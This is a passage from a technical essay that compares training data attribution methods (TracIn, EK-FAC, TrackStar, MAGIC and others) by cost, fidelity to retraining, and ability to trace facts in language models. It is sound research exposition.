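TracIn does not use the curvature. If training takes a step of size *η* on page *m*, the parameters move by −*η*∇ℓₘ and the loss on the answer changes by about −*η*∇ℓₐ · ∇ℓₘ. TracIn adds up these products over several checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training, so it covers more of the training history than a method that uses only the final model. But as *Follow the Gradient* (2026) notes, leaving out the curvature also loses information about how strongly the other pages constrain each parameter.

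In the counting model, using gradients alone gives the lone "Paris" document a score of 1.5 and each of the thousand a score of about 1, so the difference between thin and abundant support almost disappears. If the same model stored the log-odds of *p* instead of *p* itself, these scores would be 0.074 and 0.000001. Gradient similarity therefore depends on how a model stores what it has learned. The full formula gives 0.111 and 0.000001 either way.

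EK-FAC, the method Grosse and colleagues used, approximates the curvature. It treats the network's layers as independent and builds each layer's curvature from two much smaller tables, one describing the layer's inputs and the other the gradients at its outputs. A layer with 10,000 inputs and 10,000 outputs has 100 million weights, so its full curvature table would have 10 million billion entries. The two smaller tables have 200 million entries in total, and EK-FAC adds a correction with another 100 million.

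The method loses interactions between layers and some of the structure within each layer. Grosse and colleagues also applied it only to the model's multilayer perceptrons, which hold most of the parameters, and left out the attention layers that move information between words. But they need to fit the curvature only once per model, while the older approach could take thousands of steps for each question, with each step requiring at least as much computation as a gradient.

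Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, replace the inverse Hessian with sampling. They repeatedly change the trained parameters at random, keeping them near their original values, and record the losses on the training pages and the answer after each change. If the loss on a page and the loss on the answer tend to rise and fall together, the two probably depend on the same parameters. The influence score is the covariance between these losses. This method is exact for the counting model. If *p* varies over the range that one document leaves plausible, the covariance between *p* and its logarithm is 1/9, which is again 0.111.

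The method works for any differentiable architecture and can score individual words with little compute, but every random draw requires running the model over all the training pages under study. A forward pass takes roughly a third as much compute as a training step on the same text, so 300 draws over a whole corpus would take as much as about 100 passes of training. Kreer and colleagues recommend their method for small numbers of questions and for fine-grained work. They also note that sampling around a large network may be biased, and that they lack a rigorous way to choose the settings that determine how far the parameters can move.

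### Storing the gradients

Even with a fast approximation of the curvature, computing influence still requires a gradient for every page. Grosse and colleagues estimate that searching a whole pretraining corpus this way would cost as much as pretraining the model, which cost millions of dollars in 2023. A simple implementation would repeat the whole search for every question.

Two methods reduced the computation needed. The first processed many questions together, compressing the gradients of the answers so that hundreds fit in memory and computing each page's gradient once for all of them. The second used a word search to select 10,000 sequences for each question and computed influence only for those. At 512 tokens per sequence, that is about 5 million tokens, roughly one three-millionth of the 15-trillion-token Apertus corpus. But the word search misses any influential page that shares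 few words with the question or answer. A check built on it might find a page that states the fact and miss that the answer came from somewhere else.

Another solution is to compute every page's gradient once and store it. A full gradient has as many numbers as the model has parameters, so methods such as TRAK and LoGra shrink it by random projection. They multiply the gradient by a table of random numbers to get a much shorter list. Gradients that point in similar directions usually still do after projection. Projection also shrinks the curvature table. LoGra saves more memory by projecting each layer's inputs and outputs separately, which avoids storing one large random table.

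The drawback is a trade-off between accuracy and storage, because shorter lists lose more of the differences between pages and longer ones take up more disk space. *LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) measured storage and running time on GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) with 487 test passages. EK-FAC stored only 2.1 GiB (a gibibyte is about 1.07 gigabytes) but took 20 hours because it recomputed the training gradients. With its longest lists, LoGra took 211 seconds, 96 percent of which it spent loading gradients, but needed 575 GiB of storage.

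LoRIF compresses the stored gradients further. LoGra keeps a small grid of numbers for each page and layer, and LoRIF approximates that grid with one column and one row. In the version that *Follow the Gradient* uses, this reduces 1,024 numbers to 64. On a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, LoRIF cut storage from 1,639 GiB to 81 GiB and the time for 1,000 questions from 782 seconds to 36, but it scored slightly lower on a test of influence. It also worked on the 70-billion-parameter Apertus model with 3.8 million examples. But all of these were fine-tuning examples, and Li and colleagues leave tests at pretraining scale to future work.

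TrackStar has handled a whole pretraining corpus. Chang and colleagues at Google DeepMind used it on an 8-billion-parameter model and all 365 million passages of its training data, about 160 billion tokens. It processes each gradient in four steps:

- It divides each entry by that entry's typical size, so that a few unusually active parameters don't dominate.
- It projects the result down to 65,536 numbers.
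- It applies an approximate curvature correction that also reduces the weight of whatever the test questions have in common, such as their wording.
- It scales the list to a length of 1, so that long or unusual passages don't score highly on every question.

Because both lists have length 1, their product measures only how closely they point in the same direction, on a scale from −1 to 1. TrackStar can therefore rank passages, but its scores don't estimate how much the answer's probability would change, and there is no threshold score at which a passage begins to matter.

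### MAGIC, which follows the whole training run

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) computes the influence function exactly instead of approximating it around the finished model. It starts from the loss on the answer and works backwards through training. At each step, it calculates how the weight of every example in that batch affected the final loss, then adds up the contributions. Storing the model's state at every step would take too much space, so the algorithm keeps a few states and recomputes the others as needed.

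Developers usually start training from random parameters and shuffle the data, so a second run on the same data produces a somewhat different model. Most attribution methods estimate a page's average effect over many such runs. MAGIC instead fixes the random choices and estimates the page's effect on the one model they produce. That is the right target for checking an answer, because a user receives the answer from one model.

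In practice, MAGIC takes three to five times as much compute for each answer as training the model. For one test image and a small image classifier, MAGIC took 15 minutes on a single GPU, and TRAK and EK-FAC were 20 to 100 times slower. For a thousand answers, MAGIC would need as much compute as 3,000 to 5,000 training runs, while TRAK and EK-FAC would need little more than they do for one. The largest model in Ilyas and Engstrom's experiments was Gemma-2B, and they traced only its fine-tuning. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) reports other uses of the underlying method on models up to the same size.

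MAGIC also requires training to be smooth, meaning that a small change in an example's weight has a small and regular effect. Many standard training recipes aren't smooth. One workaround is to treat the model after its first few hundred steps as the starting point, but MAGIC then can't trace anything the model learned earlier.

Two papers try to share computation across many questions. In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) use one backward pass to measure a weighted mixture of several answers. For 500 answers, they made 50 or 100 backward passes instead of 500, each with an additional forward pass, and estimated the individual scores from the mixtures. The estimates were much worse than MAGIC's at predicting the effects of retraining, and the two models had only 10 million and 92 million parameters. *How to sketch a learning algorithm*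 (2026) proposes a preparatory step, requiring about as much computation as training, that would allow predictions about the effects of deleting data even if the questions weren't known in advance. Its experiments used a tiny model called microgpt.

Even exact influence scores can't reliably predict the effects of large changes to the training data, as the counting example showed. Ilyas and Engstrom likewise report that MAGIC's predictions get worse as they remove more of the data.

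### Costs at the scale of current corpora

The table compares the main methods. The last two columns give a large published test and who ran it.

| Method | Main computation | Storage | Model and data | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient similarity, as in TracIn but with one checkpoint | One gradient per passage, then comparison with each question | About 87 TB of projected gradients | 8 billion parameters, 160 billion tokens | Chang and colleagues |
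| EK-FAC | Curvature once per model, then new gradients for each batch of questions | Curvature tables, about three times the size of a square layer | 52 billion parameters, at least 10 million sequences (about 5 billion tokens) | Grosse and colleagues |
| LoGra | One gradient per example, then comparison with each question | 1,815 GiB | 70 billion parameters, 3.8 million fine-tuning examples | Li and colleagues |
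| LoRIF | As for LoGra, with further compression | 334 to 1,335 GiB | As for LoGra | Li and colleagues |
| TrackStar | One gradient per passage, then comparison with each question | 87 TB | 8 billion parameters, 160 billion tokens | Chang and colleagues |
| Bayesian influence functions | A forward pass over all the examples for every random draw | One loss per example and draw | 2.8 billion parameters, samples from the Pile, a public text corpus | Kreer and colleagues |
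| MAGIC | Three to five training runs per answer | A few saved training states at a time | 2 billion parameters, fine-tuning only | Ilyas and Engstrom |

Even the 160 billion tokens in Chang and colleagues' test are only 2.7 percent of Dolma 3, Olmo 3's training corpus, and about 1 percent of the Apertus corpus. If storage grew in proportion to tokens, a TrackStar index would take about 3,200 terabytes for Dolma 3 and 8,200 for Apertus. LoRIF's twentyfold compression might shrink the Apertus index to about 400 terabytes, if LoRIF stayed accurate on pretraining data.

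Computing the gradients is the more demanding part. A pass over 15 trillion tokens with a 70-billion-parameter model needs about 820 times as much computation as Chang and colleagues' pass, because the corpus is 94 times as large and the model is nearly nine times as large. This would roughly double the computation needed for pretraining. The index would also have to be rebuilt for every new model, since gradients depend on the parameters.

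A company that has already paid for pretraining could do this once for an important model. Using the index while a user waits for an answer would be harder. At the speed of Li and colleagues' LoGra test on Olmo 3, reading 8,200 terabytes would take one machine about six weeks and a hundred machines about ten hours, though many questions could be processed at the same time. That might be fast enough to audit a few thousand answers, but not to check every reply.

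Faster methods are still appearing. *STRIDE* (2026) estimates influence from the effects of changing subsets of the data, and was more than ten times faster than the best earlier method in its comparison. Its largest test used a 1.38-billion-parameter model and 18.2 billion tokens. On this evidence, the first premise holds for corpora of up to a few hundred billion tokens. For trillions of tokens, computing influence looks feasible for the developer of a large model but is untested.

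### Tracing through post-training

Each of these figures covers either pretraining or fine-tuning, but a user sees the combined result of both. Chang and colleagues traced a model that had only been pretrained. Li and colleagues traced only fine-tuning examples, and Chen and colleagues kept the pretrained starting point fixed in their experiment with a language model.

Some of the answers Grosse and colleagues studied came from a fine-tuned assistant, but they computed the influence scores on smaller, pretrained models. They say that their results help explain how a response entered the model's "initial repertoire" before fine-tuning. The scores don't explain why the finished assistant chose that response over another. For the moon question, they might show where the model could have learned "3,475 kilometres", but not why it gives that answer without hedging.

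The formula doesn't extend easily to a model trained in two phases, pretraining and post-training. It assumes that the final parameters minimise one total loss, but post-training moves them away from the minimum for the pretraining data. Tracing a pretraining page's effect on the finished model requires calculating how the page shifted the pretrained parameters and then how that shift changed post-training. MAGIC's backward pass could do this in principle if both phases were smooth, but it would take several times as much compute as the two phases together.

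Reinforcement learning adds another difficulty. In this kind of post-training, the model writes practice answers and learns from their scores. Removing a pretraining page could change those answers, so there is no fixed list of examples for the formula to weight.

### Whether an outsider can check the result

Outsiders need the training data, which the leading companies keep private, and they also need the model's weights. TracIn also requires checkpoints saved during training. TrackStar uses statistics that the training program collects about typical gradient sizes. MAGIC requires repeating the training run with the same random choices and data order.

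For fully open models, software is becoming less of an obstacle. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) introduces a free library that includes the first open-source versions of MAGIC and TrackStar. An outsider could use such tools to check a developer's score for one page, using the same approximation of the curvature. Checking that this page ranks highest is much harder, because any other page might outrank it. If an auditor scores a million random pages from a corpus of a billion and finds none with a higher score, the auditor can be about 95 percent confident that no more than three pages in a million rank higher, but that could still be 3,000 pages in the full corpus.

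Karchmer and colleagues designed a way for a "verifier" with little computing power to check attribution scores from a "prover" with much more. The prover supplies a score for each training example, and together the scores predict how the model's output would change if it were trained on any subset of the data.

The verifier can test the scores by training models on a few random subsets and checking how well the scores predict their outputs. This measures the error in the scores but not how small the error could have been, which the verifier also needs to know. Karchmer and colleagues give the example of a company that pays people in proportion to the influence of their data. The company could halve every score to save money, and the verifier might see only a moderate error with nothing to compare it to.

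Their protocol provides that comparison without requiring the verifier to find the best scores:

1. The verifier sends the prover a long list of random subsets, with the random settings for each training run, and secretly marks some of them for checking.

2. The prover trains a model on every subset and returns the models along with its attribution scores.

3. The verifier repeats the marked training runs and rejects everything if any of the models differ.

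4. If they all match, the verifier uses the returned models to estimate both the error of the prover's scores and the smallest error that any set of scores could achieve. It accepts the scores if the two are close.

The verifier's work grows with 1/*ε*² and the list of subsets with 1/*ε*³, where *ε* is the permitted gap between the two errors (not the extra weight in the influence formula). For a gap of 0.1, that means on the order of 100 training runs for the verifier and 1,000 for the prover, before constant factors. A prover who cheats on many runs will probably be caught, and Karchmer and colleagues prove that cheating on a few won't distort the estimates enough to matter. Checking many answers adds few runs, because the number of runs grows only with the logarithm of the number of answers.

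The protocol's main achievement is that the verifier's number of training runs doesn't depend on the size of the dataset, though the cost of each run still does. If a pretraining run costs millions of dollars, a hundred runs would cost hundreds of millions, and the prover would have to pay for a thousand. The verifier also needs the training data, so the protocol doesn't help with closed models. It is practical for small models and perhaps for short fine-tuning runs.

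It also guarantees only that the scores predict well on average over random subsets, which is a weak guarantee for facts that many documents support. In the counting example, training on a random half of the thousand "Paris" documents almost always gives a probability of about 0.998. A prover could give every document a score of zero, predict 0.998 each time and be almost exactly right. The verifier would accept those scores, although they don't show that a thousand documents support the answer.

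## Whether influence scores predict what retraining does

In a fidelity test, researchers remove some of the training data or change its weight, retrain the model, and check whether its output changes as the attribution scores predicted. The second premise depends on these tests. If a page's score doesn't predict what happens when the model trains without that page, the score can't show that an answer rests on that page.

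### The linear datamodeling score

The usual measure of fidelity is the linear datamodeling score. Researchers compute it for one answer in four steps:

1. They make many copies of the training set and leave a different random portion, such as 1 percent, out of each.
2. They train a model on each copy and record its loss on the answer.
3. They predict each of those losses by adding up the influence scores of the missing examples. This addition is what makes the measure "linear".
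4. They rank the copies by predicted loss and by actual loss, and calculate the Spearman correlation between the two rankings.

A Spearman correlation of 1 means that the rankings agree completely, 0 means that they are unrelated, and −1 means that one reverses the other. If the predicted ranks of five copies are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and the actual ranks are 2, 1, 3, 5, 4, the correlation is 0.8. If the predicted and actual losses are roughly normally distributed, scores with a correlation of 0.25 would correctly pick which of two copies has the higher loss 58 percent of the time. A correlation of 0.5 corresponds to 67 percent and 0.96 to 91 percent, compared with 50 percent for random guessing.

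The measure depends on how the predictions rank, not on their size, so halving every influence score would leave it unchanged. Ilyas and Engstrom found that predictions from TRAK and EK-FAC were not of the right order of magnitude, and had to rescale them to plot them beside the true losses.

Random removal also rarely tests what matters for entitlement, which is how the model would answer without any support. If only two pages state a fact, a copy trained without a random 1 percent of the data has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing both.

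### Fragility in deep networks

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, tested influence functions on networks of increasing size. They removed one training example at a time, trained the finished model a little further without it, and compared the change in loss with the influence score.

The first test used a network small enough for the Hessian to be computed exactly, trained on measurements of iris flowers. With weight decay, a penalty on large parameters that makes the loss more bowl-shaped, the Spearman correlation between influence scores and the effects of retraining was 0.97. Without weight decay, it was 0.51. Widening the network from 8 units to 50 reduced the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56. Because the Hessian was exact, these errors can't have come from approximating the curvature.

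Influence scores predicted the effects of retraining less accurately for deeper networks. On images of handwritten digits, the correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.87 for a network with 2,600 parameters but 0.22 for ResNet-50, a standard deep image classifier. On ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs, it was below 0.15 for both of the test images examined.

The accuracy of the scores also depended on the test image. For each network, Basu and colleagues compared the image with the highest loss to one with a median loss. In nine of eleven combinations of network and dataset trained with weight decay, the scores were less accurate for the median image. A confident answer normally has a low loss, so the scores may be least accurate for the answers that the proposal is meant to check. This evidence is weak because each comparison used only one image of each kind.

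Some of the disagreement came from the retraining rather than the scores. When Basu and colleagues trained the ImageNet model for two more passes without removing any data, the loss on one test image changed by 0.68. The effect of removing one photograph would be very hard to detect alongside a change that large. Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) re-examined the experiments and the procedures for validating influence functions in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, and described the reason for the fragility as still unclear.

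### The proximal Bregman response

A more thorough reply is that influence functions answer a different question. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, divided the disagreement with retraining into five parts:

- **Warm start.** Influence functions describe an adjustment to the finished model, but full retraining starts again from the initial parameters.
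- **Proximity.** The *λ* added to the curvature holds the parameters near their current values, and ordinary retraining has no such restraint.
- **Non-convergence.** If training stopped early, some of the change after retraining comes from training for longer and has nothing to do with the missing example.
- **Linearization.** The formula extends a straight line from the current model, while the true response curves.
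- **Solver error.** Software only approximates the product of the inverse curvature and the gradient.

The warm-start, proximity and non-convergence gaps accounted for most of the disagreement in neural networks, including a two-layer language model. Bae and colleagues don't regard these as errors, because they reflect a different target. They call that target the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). It gives the parameters that minimise

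average mismatch with the finished model's outputs − *ε* × loss on the page + (*λ*/2) × squared distance from the finished parameters

The Bregman divergence measures the mismatch. For the loss that language models use, minimising it amounts to training on the finished model's own predictions instead of the real text. The PBRF therefore describes a model that gets worse at predicting one page while changing as little as possible otherwise.

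Bae and colleagues removed 20 random training examples, one at a time, from classifiers of handwritten digits. They then compared the influence scores with three versions of the true effect. The table gives the Spearman correlations.

| Network | Retraining from the start | Retraining from the finished model | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
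| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

With only 20 removals, chance would produce a correlation beyond ±0.45 about one time in twenty, so the middle column is hard to interpret. The difference between the outer columns is much too large and consistent to be chance. Grosse and colleagues therefore adopted the PBRF as the target for their language models.

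This reply supports the calculation but not the second premise, which is about retraining. A score that matches the PBRF shows that the finished model can't easily get worse at a page without also becoming less likely to give the answer. That is useful information about how the model stores what it has learned, and may be enough to find mislabelled examples, one of the uses Bae and colleagues recommend. It doesn't establish that a model trained without the page would have answered differently. Redundancy is also a problem for the PBRF, because the mismatch term penalizes any change that would make the model worse at other pages stating the same fact.

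### Doubts about fine-tuned language models

Li, Zhao and colleagues (not the LoRIF team) concluded in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) that influence functions perform poorly in most settings. They fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter chat models, Llama 2 and Mistral, using LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. In one experiment, they mixed 20 harmful examples with benign ones, then checked whether the example with the highest influence score for a harmful response was itself harmful.

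When half the examples were harmful, three influence methods succeeded 92.5 to 95 percent of the time on Llama 2. With 20 harmful examples and 230 benign ones, they succeeded 0.1 to 7.3 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent for random choice. A simple comparison of the model's internal representations, which does not estimate cause, succeeded 97.7 percent of the time.

Most of these experiments did not test fidelity. In a second task, Li and colleagues assumed that the most influential examples for a sentence expressing one emotion would be others expressing the same emotion. That assumption favours the comparison of representations, which measures similarity. The harmful-data experiment is stronger evidence because it included a retraining comparison. Fine-tuning on benign examples alone left the success rate of harmful requests at 0.48 percent, and adding the 20 harmful examples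 raised it to about 90 percent. Those examples clearly caused the behaviour as a group, but the influence scores mostly failed to identify them.

One explanation Li and colleagues offer is that under LoRA the damped inverse curvature is close to a multiple of the identity matrix, so the full formula gives almost the same ranking as plain gradient similarity. They also argue that the definition of influence is itself flawed, because changes in parameters don't track changes in behaviour. Harmful and benign fine-tuning moved the parameters equally far, yet only the harmful kind undid the safety training. But an influence score multiplies the parameter change by the answer's gradient, so it also depends on the direction of the change, and two changes of equal length can have very different scores.

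MAGIC comes closest to directly testing the definition because it computes the influence function exactly. Ilyas and Engstrom fine-tuned Gemma-2B, also with LoRA, and used MAGIC to predict the model's loss on multiple-choice questions when they left out random portions of the fine-tuning data. With 1 percent left out, MAGIC's average datamodeling score was 0.97, while existing methods did no better than random guessing. On a small image classifier, MAGIC scored 0.96 and existing methods scored about 0.25.

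Li and colleagues therefore seem to be right about the approximations but wrong about the definition. The comparison somewhat favors MAGIC, because the test holds the random choices fixed and only MAGIC is designed for that. MAGIC's accuracy also fell when Ilyas and Engstrom dropped 20 percent of the data.

### Noise between training runs

If two training runs on the same data produce different models, no method can fully predict how removing a page from that data will change the model. The average squared error of a prediction is the squared error in predicting the average model plus the variance between runs, and better attribution reduces only the first.

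In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) treat a training run as a random draw from the models that a dataset could produce. They define an example's influence as the difference between the distributions of models trained with and without it. In their words, "Leave-one-out is not broken, just noisy". Low correlation with single retraining runs can be the expected result even when a method predicts the change in the distribution well.

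Suppose removing a page lowers the logarithm of an answer's probability by 0.01 on average, while random variation between training runs gives that logarithm a standard deviation of 0.1. For the measured drop to be about twice its standard error, a researcher would need about 800 runs with the page and another 800 without it. Checking influence scores by leave-one-out retraining is impractical at that scale, which is one reason researchers remove larger portions of the data.

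When researchers average over runs, the linear datamodeling score measures only how well a method predicts changes in the mean, so it can miss changes in how much predictions vary between runs. In a small curve-fitting task, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that removing one data point shifted the average prediction most, while removing its neighbour had a modest effect on the average but made predictions vary far more from run to run. Similarly, a page could make a model reliable about a fact without changing its average answer much.

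This suggests another test of whether a model is entitled to be confident. A model would presumably learn a well-supported diameter in every training run, while its guess about an obscure moon might vary between runs. A developer who could afford several runs could look for that variation without tracing answers to training data. But some guesses would be the same each time, because every run would learn the same misleading pattern.

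Mlodozeniec and colleagues also strengthen the theoretical case for influence functions. They prove that, under certain assumptions, differentiating through a long training run leads to the influence function, apart from a component along flat directions of the loss. The proof requires training to settle at a local minimum, which language models seldom reach, though the minimum need not be unique. Their experiments used small networks and datasets.

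### Following the training run more cheaply

Methods that follow the training run need not assume that it has converged, but they need an accurate description of each step. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that existing methods assume the wrong optimizer, plain gradient descent. Developers normally train with AdamW, which keeps running averages of past gradients and uses them to set a different step size for each parameter.

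Under plain gradient descent, leaving an example out of one step shifts the parameters by the step size *η* times the example's gradient. Each later step multiplies that shift by (*I* − *ηH*), where *H* is the curvature at that step. Multiplying the final shift by the answer's gradient gives the estimated effect on the answer. With AdamW, leaving the example out also changes the optimizer's running averages, which affect every later step, so Deng and colleagues track the parameters and the averages together.

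They tested both versions by leaving an example out of a single training step and completing the run. On GPT-2, trained further on Wikipedia text, the correction raised the Spearman correlation from 0.37–0.48 to 0.73–0.84, depending on the learning rate. On a fine-tuned Llama model with 1 billion parameters, the correlation rose from 0.16–0.33 to 0.28–0.67. Even with the correction, scores with a correlation of 0.28 would order a pair of examples correctly only about 59 percent of the time.

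The remaining error grows with the learning rate and with the number of training steps left. This makes common facts harder to trace accurately if models learn them early, because the effects of early pages pass through the most steps. The test was also easier than predicting the effect of removing a page altogether, because the example stayed in the data at every other step where it appeared.

Deng and colleagues derived a formula that estimates the error for each example without retraining. Its estimates had Spearman correlations of 0.83 to 0.89 with the true errors. If this holds for larger models, a tracing tool could report which of its scores are likely to be inaccurate.

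### Removing groups of examples

Removing a group of examples has an effect large enough to measure, but that effect is harder to predict. As the counting example showed, scores for redundant pages can add up to far less than the pages' joint effect. In Bae and colleagues' experiments, the linearization error rose sharply as they removed more examples. *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) studies these effects but measures them against the PBRF, so an estimate that closely matches the PBRF could still fail to predict retraining.

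A less demanding test is whether removing high-scoring examples has a larger effect than removing others. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence that it can. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, they trained 270 language models of 67 million parameters on data with different sentences removed, to study how models learn a grammatical construction from sentences that don't directly contain it. For example, a model should prefer "Most adults who left Victoria noticed themselves" to the same sentence ending in "herself".

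In one study, researchers tested 15 grammatical phenomena. For each, they set aside sentences that directly showed the construction, ranked the rest of the corpus by influence and removed the top 60,000 sentences, about 2.5 percent. They then retrained the model from the same initial parameters on the remaining data, in the same order. Accuracy on new test sentences fell further than it did after removing random sentences of similar length and vocabulary. This was true for every phenomenon from all five starting points, with a median extra drop of about 12 percentage points. Removing the sentences that BM25 ranked highest reduced accuracy less, so the influence scores reflected more than word overlap.

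The effects were also specific. Removing the influential sentences for one phenomenon lowered accuracy on that phenomenon by a median of 11.4 points, while removing those for another lowered it by only 0.3. But Dai and colleagues caution that their experiment doesn't show that scores predict the size of an effect, and that the scores may miss redundancy within a group. The largest drops tended to occur where the original model was weakest. Removing influential sentences might have a quite different effect on a fact that a model has learned well from many sources.

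Coalson, Bae and colleagues (*IF-GUIDE*, 2025) had much less success with toxic language. They scored the training documents of a 160-million-parameter Pythia model for their influence on toxic outputs, removed the highest-scoring ones and retrained from scratch. Matlin and colleagues report that removing the top tenth of documents reduced toxicity by at most 10 percent. Removing half reduced it by 33 percent but also made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text.

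The document scores mixed the effect of toxic passages with the effects of common function words and odd tokens in harmless text. Coalson and colleagues then subtracted the gradient for non-toxic outputs and looked for clusters of high-scoring tokens, which made up about 2 percent of the data. Penalising those tokens during pretraining cut toxicity by a factor of 4 to 10 in models of up to 1 billion parameters.

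This may help explain why Dai and colleagues' removals worked, although the two projects differed in many other ways. Their scores measured what made a model prefer a correct sentence to a nearly identical incorrect one, so influences common to both largely cancelled. The same approach would suit a confidence check. A developer could trace the difference in log-probability between "3,475 kilometres" and "3,275 kilometres", rather than tracing the first answer alone. A page that had only taught the model to give four digits and a unit should then score close to zero.

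### Rewriting instead of removing

The experiment most closely related to confidence gave the most awkward result. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied abstention, which means declining to answer a question that has no known answer or rests on a false premise. They fine-tuned four open-weight models of 1 to 7 billion parameters and used EK-FAC to find the training examples that most encouraged or discouraged abstention. One of the examples that discouraged abstention paired a question about whether two pieces of music were similar "or not something you know" with a response that compared them anyway.

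Luo and colleagues then changed 2.5 percent of the fine-tuning data and trained again from the same base model. According to the scores, deleting the discouraging examples or doubling the weight of the encouraging ones should have made the model abstain more often. The effects were weak and inconsistent, and some went in the opposite direction. Other weights didn't produce a regular relationship either. As Luo and colleagues note, earlier studies had also found that deleting or upweighting influential examples often worked little better than doing the same to random ones.

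Rewriting the responses worked much better. Abstention rose in all four models when the researchers kept the questions and replaced the answers with statements of ignorance, and it fell when they substituted answers that encouraged a reply. Rewriting influential examples also had more effect than rewriting random ones, so the scores were some guide to where the model was easy to change.

For the second premise, though, the deletion result matters more, because influence scores describe the effects of deleting or reweighting examples. The failure may be due to thousands of other examples teaching the same habit, or to the many training steps between the scored model and the base model. In either case, a high score in this setting was a poor predictor of what removing the example would do. Scores may be more useful for choosing which pages to rewrite, as in the experiment that changed 3,475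 to 3,275 throughout the data.

### The fidelity that a verdict on one answer needs

A method can support a sound finding about averages while being wrong about many individual examples. Suppose only 36,000 of the 60,000 sentences that Dai and colleagues removed for some phenomenon had helped the model learn it. Removing all 60,000 could still cause a large and repeatable drop in accuracy, but someone who picked one of them at random and said the model had learned from it would be wrong 40 percent of the time. Judging whether a model is entitled to be confident in a single answer is much more like making a claim about one sentence than measuring the effect of the whole group.

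It also needs predictions of the right size. Suppose a model gives an answer a probability of 0.95, and a developer will accept that the answer depends on certain pages if training without them would reduce the probability to 0.5. That is an increase in loss of 0.64. If a method predicts this increase but could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, the true probability without those pages could be anywhere from 0.89 to 0.002. The developer would learn almost nothing, even if the method ranked pages quite well. Of the methods with published retraining tests on language models, only MAGIC has produced predictions on the right scale, and only for small random removals from fine-tuning data.

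Concluding that no influential page states a fact is harder than concluding that one does, because a developer has to trust the low scores as well as the high ones. Basu and colleagues found that even in a small network with weight decay, the scores matched retraining well for the most influential examples but were much less accurate for examples at the 30th percentile. Pages supporting a common fact are also likely to have low scores.

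On present evidence, the second premise holds for some comparisons between groups and for small changes to fine-tuning data, but no one has established it for an individual answer that a model learned in pretraining. A correlation of 0.7 would be good enough to choose which pages a person should read first, since a mistake there wastes only a few minutes, but not to certify the answer or penalise the model for it.

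A developer could measure the reliability of the verdicts directly by sampling answers, removing all the pages that supposedly supported each one, and retraining the model. If 90 of 100 verdicts proved correct, the true rate would probably be between about 83 and 94 percent. That figure would be useful, but like calibration it would describe a set of answers rather than any single one.

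## Whether the most influential examples state the fact

The third premise is that the highest-scoring examples state the fact. If a model gave 3,475 kilometres for the moon's diameter and the ten most influential pages were about telescopes, we would learn little about whether it knew the figure, even if the scores were faithful. Researchers usually test this premise by comparing attribution methods with BM25, and on real facts BM25 has usually done better.

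### Teaching a model new facts and tracing them

Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*, defined the task of fact tracing and built the first quantitative benchmark for it. Nobody knew which examples in a pretraining corpus had taught a model a particular fact, so they taught a model new facts themselves. They further trained mT5-base, a multilingual language model, on sentences from Wikipedia abstracts, with a name blanked out for the model to fill in. They then kept the facts that the model had missed before this training and got right afterwards. The sentences stating those facts had presumably taught them to the model, so a good tracing method should rank those sentences first.

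They scored each method by mean reciprocal rank (MRR), which is 1 divided by the rank of the first sentence that states the fact, averaged over all questions. If that sentence ranks 1st for one question, 2nd for another and 10th for a third, the MRR is (1 + 0.5 + 0.1) / 3, or about 0.53.

BM25 had an MRR of 0.776. The best version of TracIn, which compares gradients, reached 0.624, and a comparison of the model's internal representations reached 0.643. The other methods scored lower even though they had an easier task. To save computation, they ranked only a few hundred candidates per question, and these always included the correct sentences.

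A small candidate set can make a method look much better than it is. Chang and colleagues tested TRAK, another gradient method, and found that its MRR fell from 0.401 with 300 wrong candidates per question to 0.001 when it had to search 19.6 million sentences.

TracIn scored 0.624 with checkpoints from the original pretraining, before the model had learned the test facts, and only 0.486 with checkpoints from the training that taught them. This suggests that TracIn wasn't simply finding the examples that had taught the model. Gradients may partly measure how similar two texts are, which doesn't require the model to know the fact. Akyürek and colleagues point to another possible cause, saturation, in which gradients fade for facts the model has already learned.

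Real facts also favour BM25 because the question and the correct sentences usually share names. To remove that advantage, Akyürek and colleagues invented 5,000 entities with several names each, so that a question might use "entity-IV" where the training text had "4-entity". They also paraphrased the relations between entities. On these invented facts, TracIn had a perfect MRR of 1.00, against 0.877 for BM25. Of TracIn's top ten sentences, 99.5 percent were correct, against 52 percent for BM25.

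Gradients can therefore identify the sentences from which a model learned a fact, at least in the easiest conditions. The model could not have inferred or guessed the invented facts, because they had no connection to anything else it had learned, and the candidate sets were again small. The moon's diameter is a much harder case, because a model could infer or guess it from related facts and there are far more candidates to search.

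### Finding the fact and moving the model

Chang and colleagues repeated the comparison on a far larger scale with TrackStar, looking for the passages behind 5,415 facts in an 8-billion-parameter model. They checked whether the top passages entailed the fact. They also measured the passages' influence by giving the finished model one more training step on a passage, recording the rise in the probability of the correct answer, and averaging this over the top ten passages.

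| Passages searched | Method | MRR | Facts with an entailing passage in the top ten | Average rise in the answer's probability (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences | BM25 | 0.592 | 77.3% | 0.41 |
| | Gecko, a text-embedding model | 0.620 | 79.4% | 0.31 |
| | TrackStar | 0.365 | 49.6% | 0.90 |
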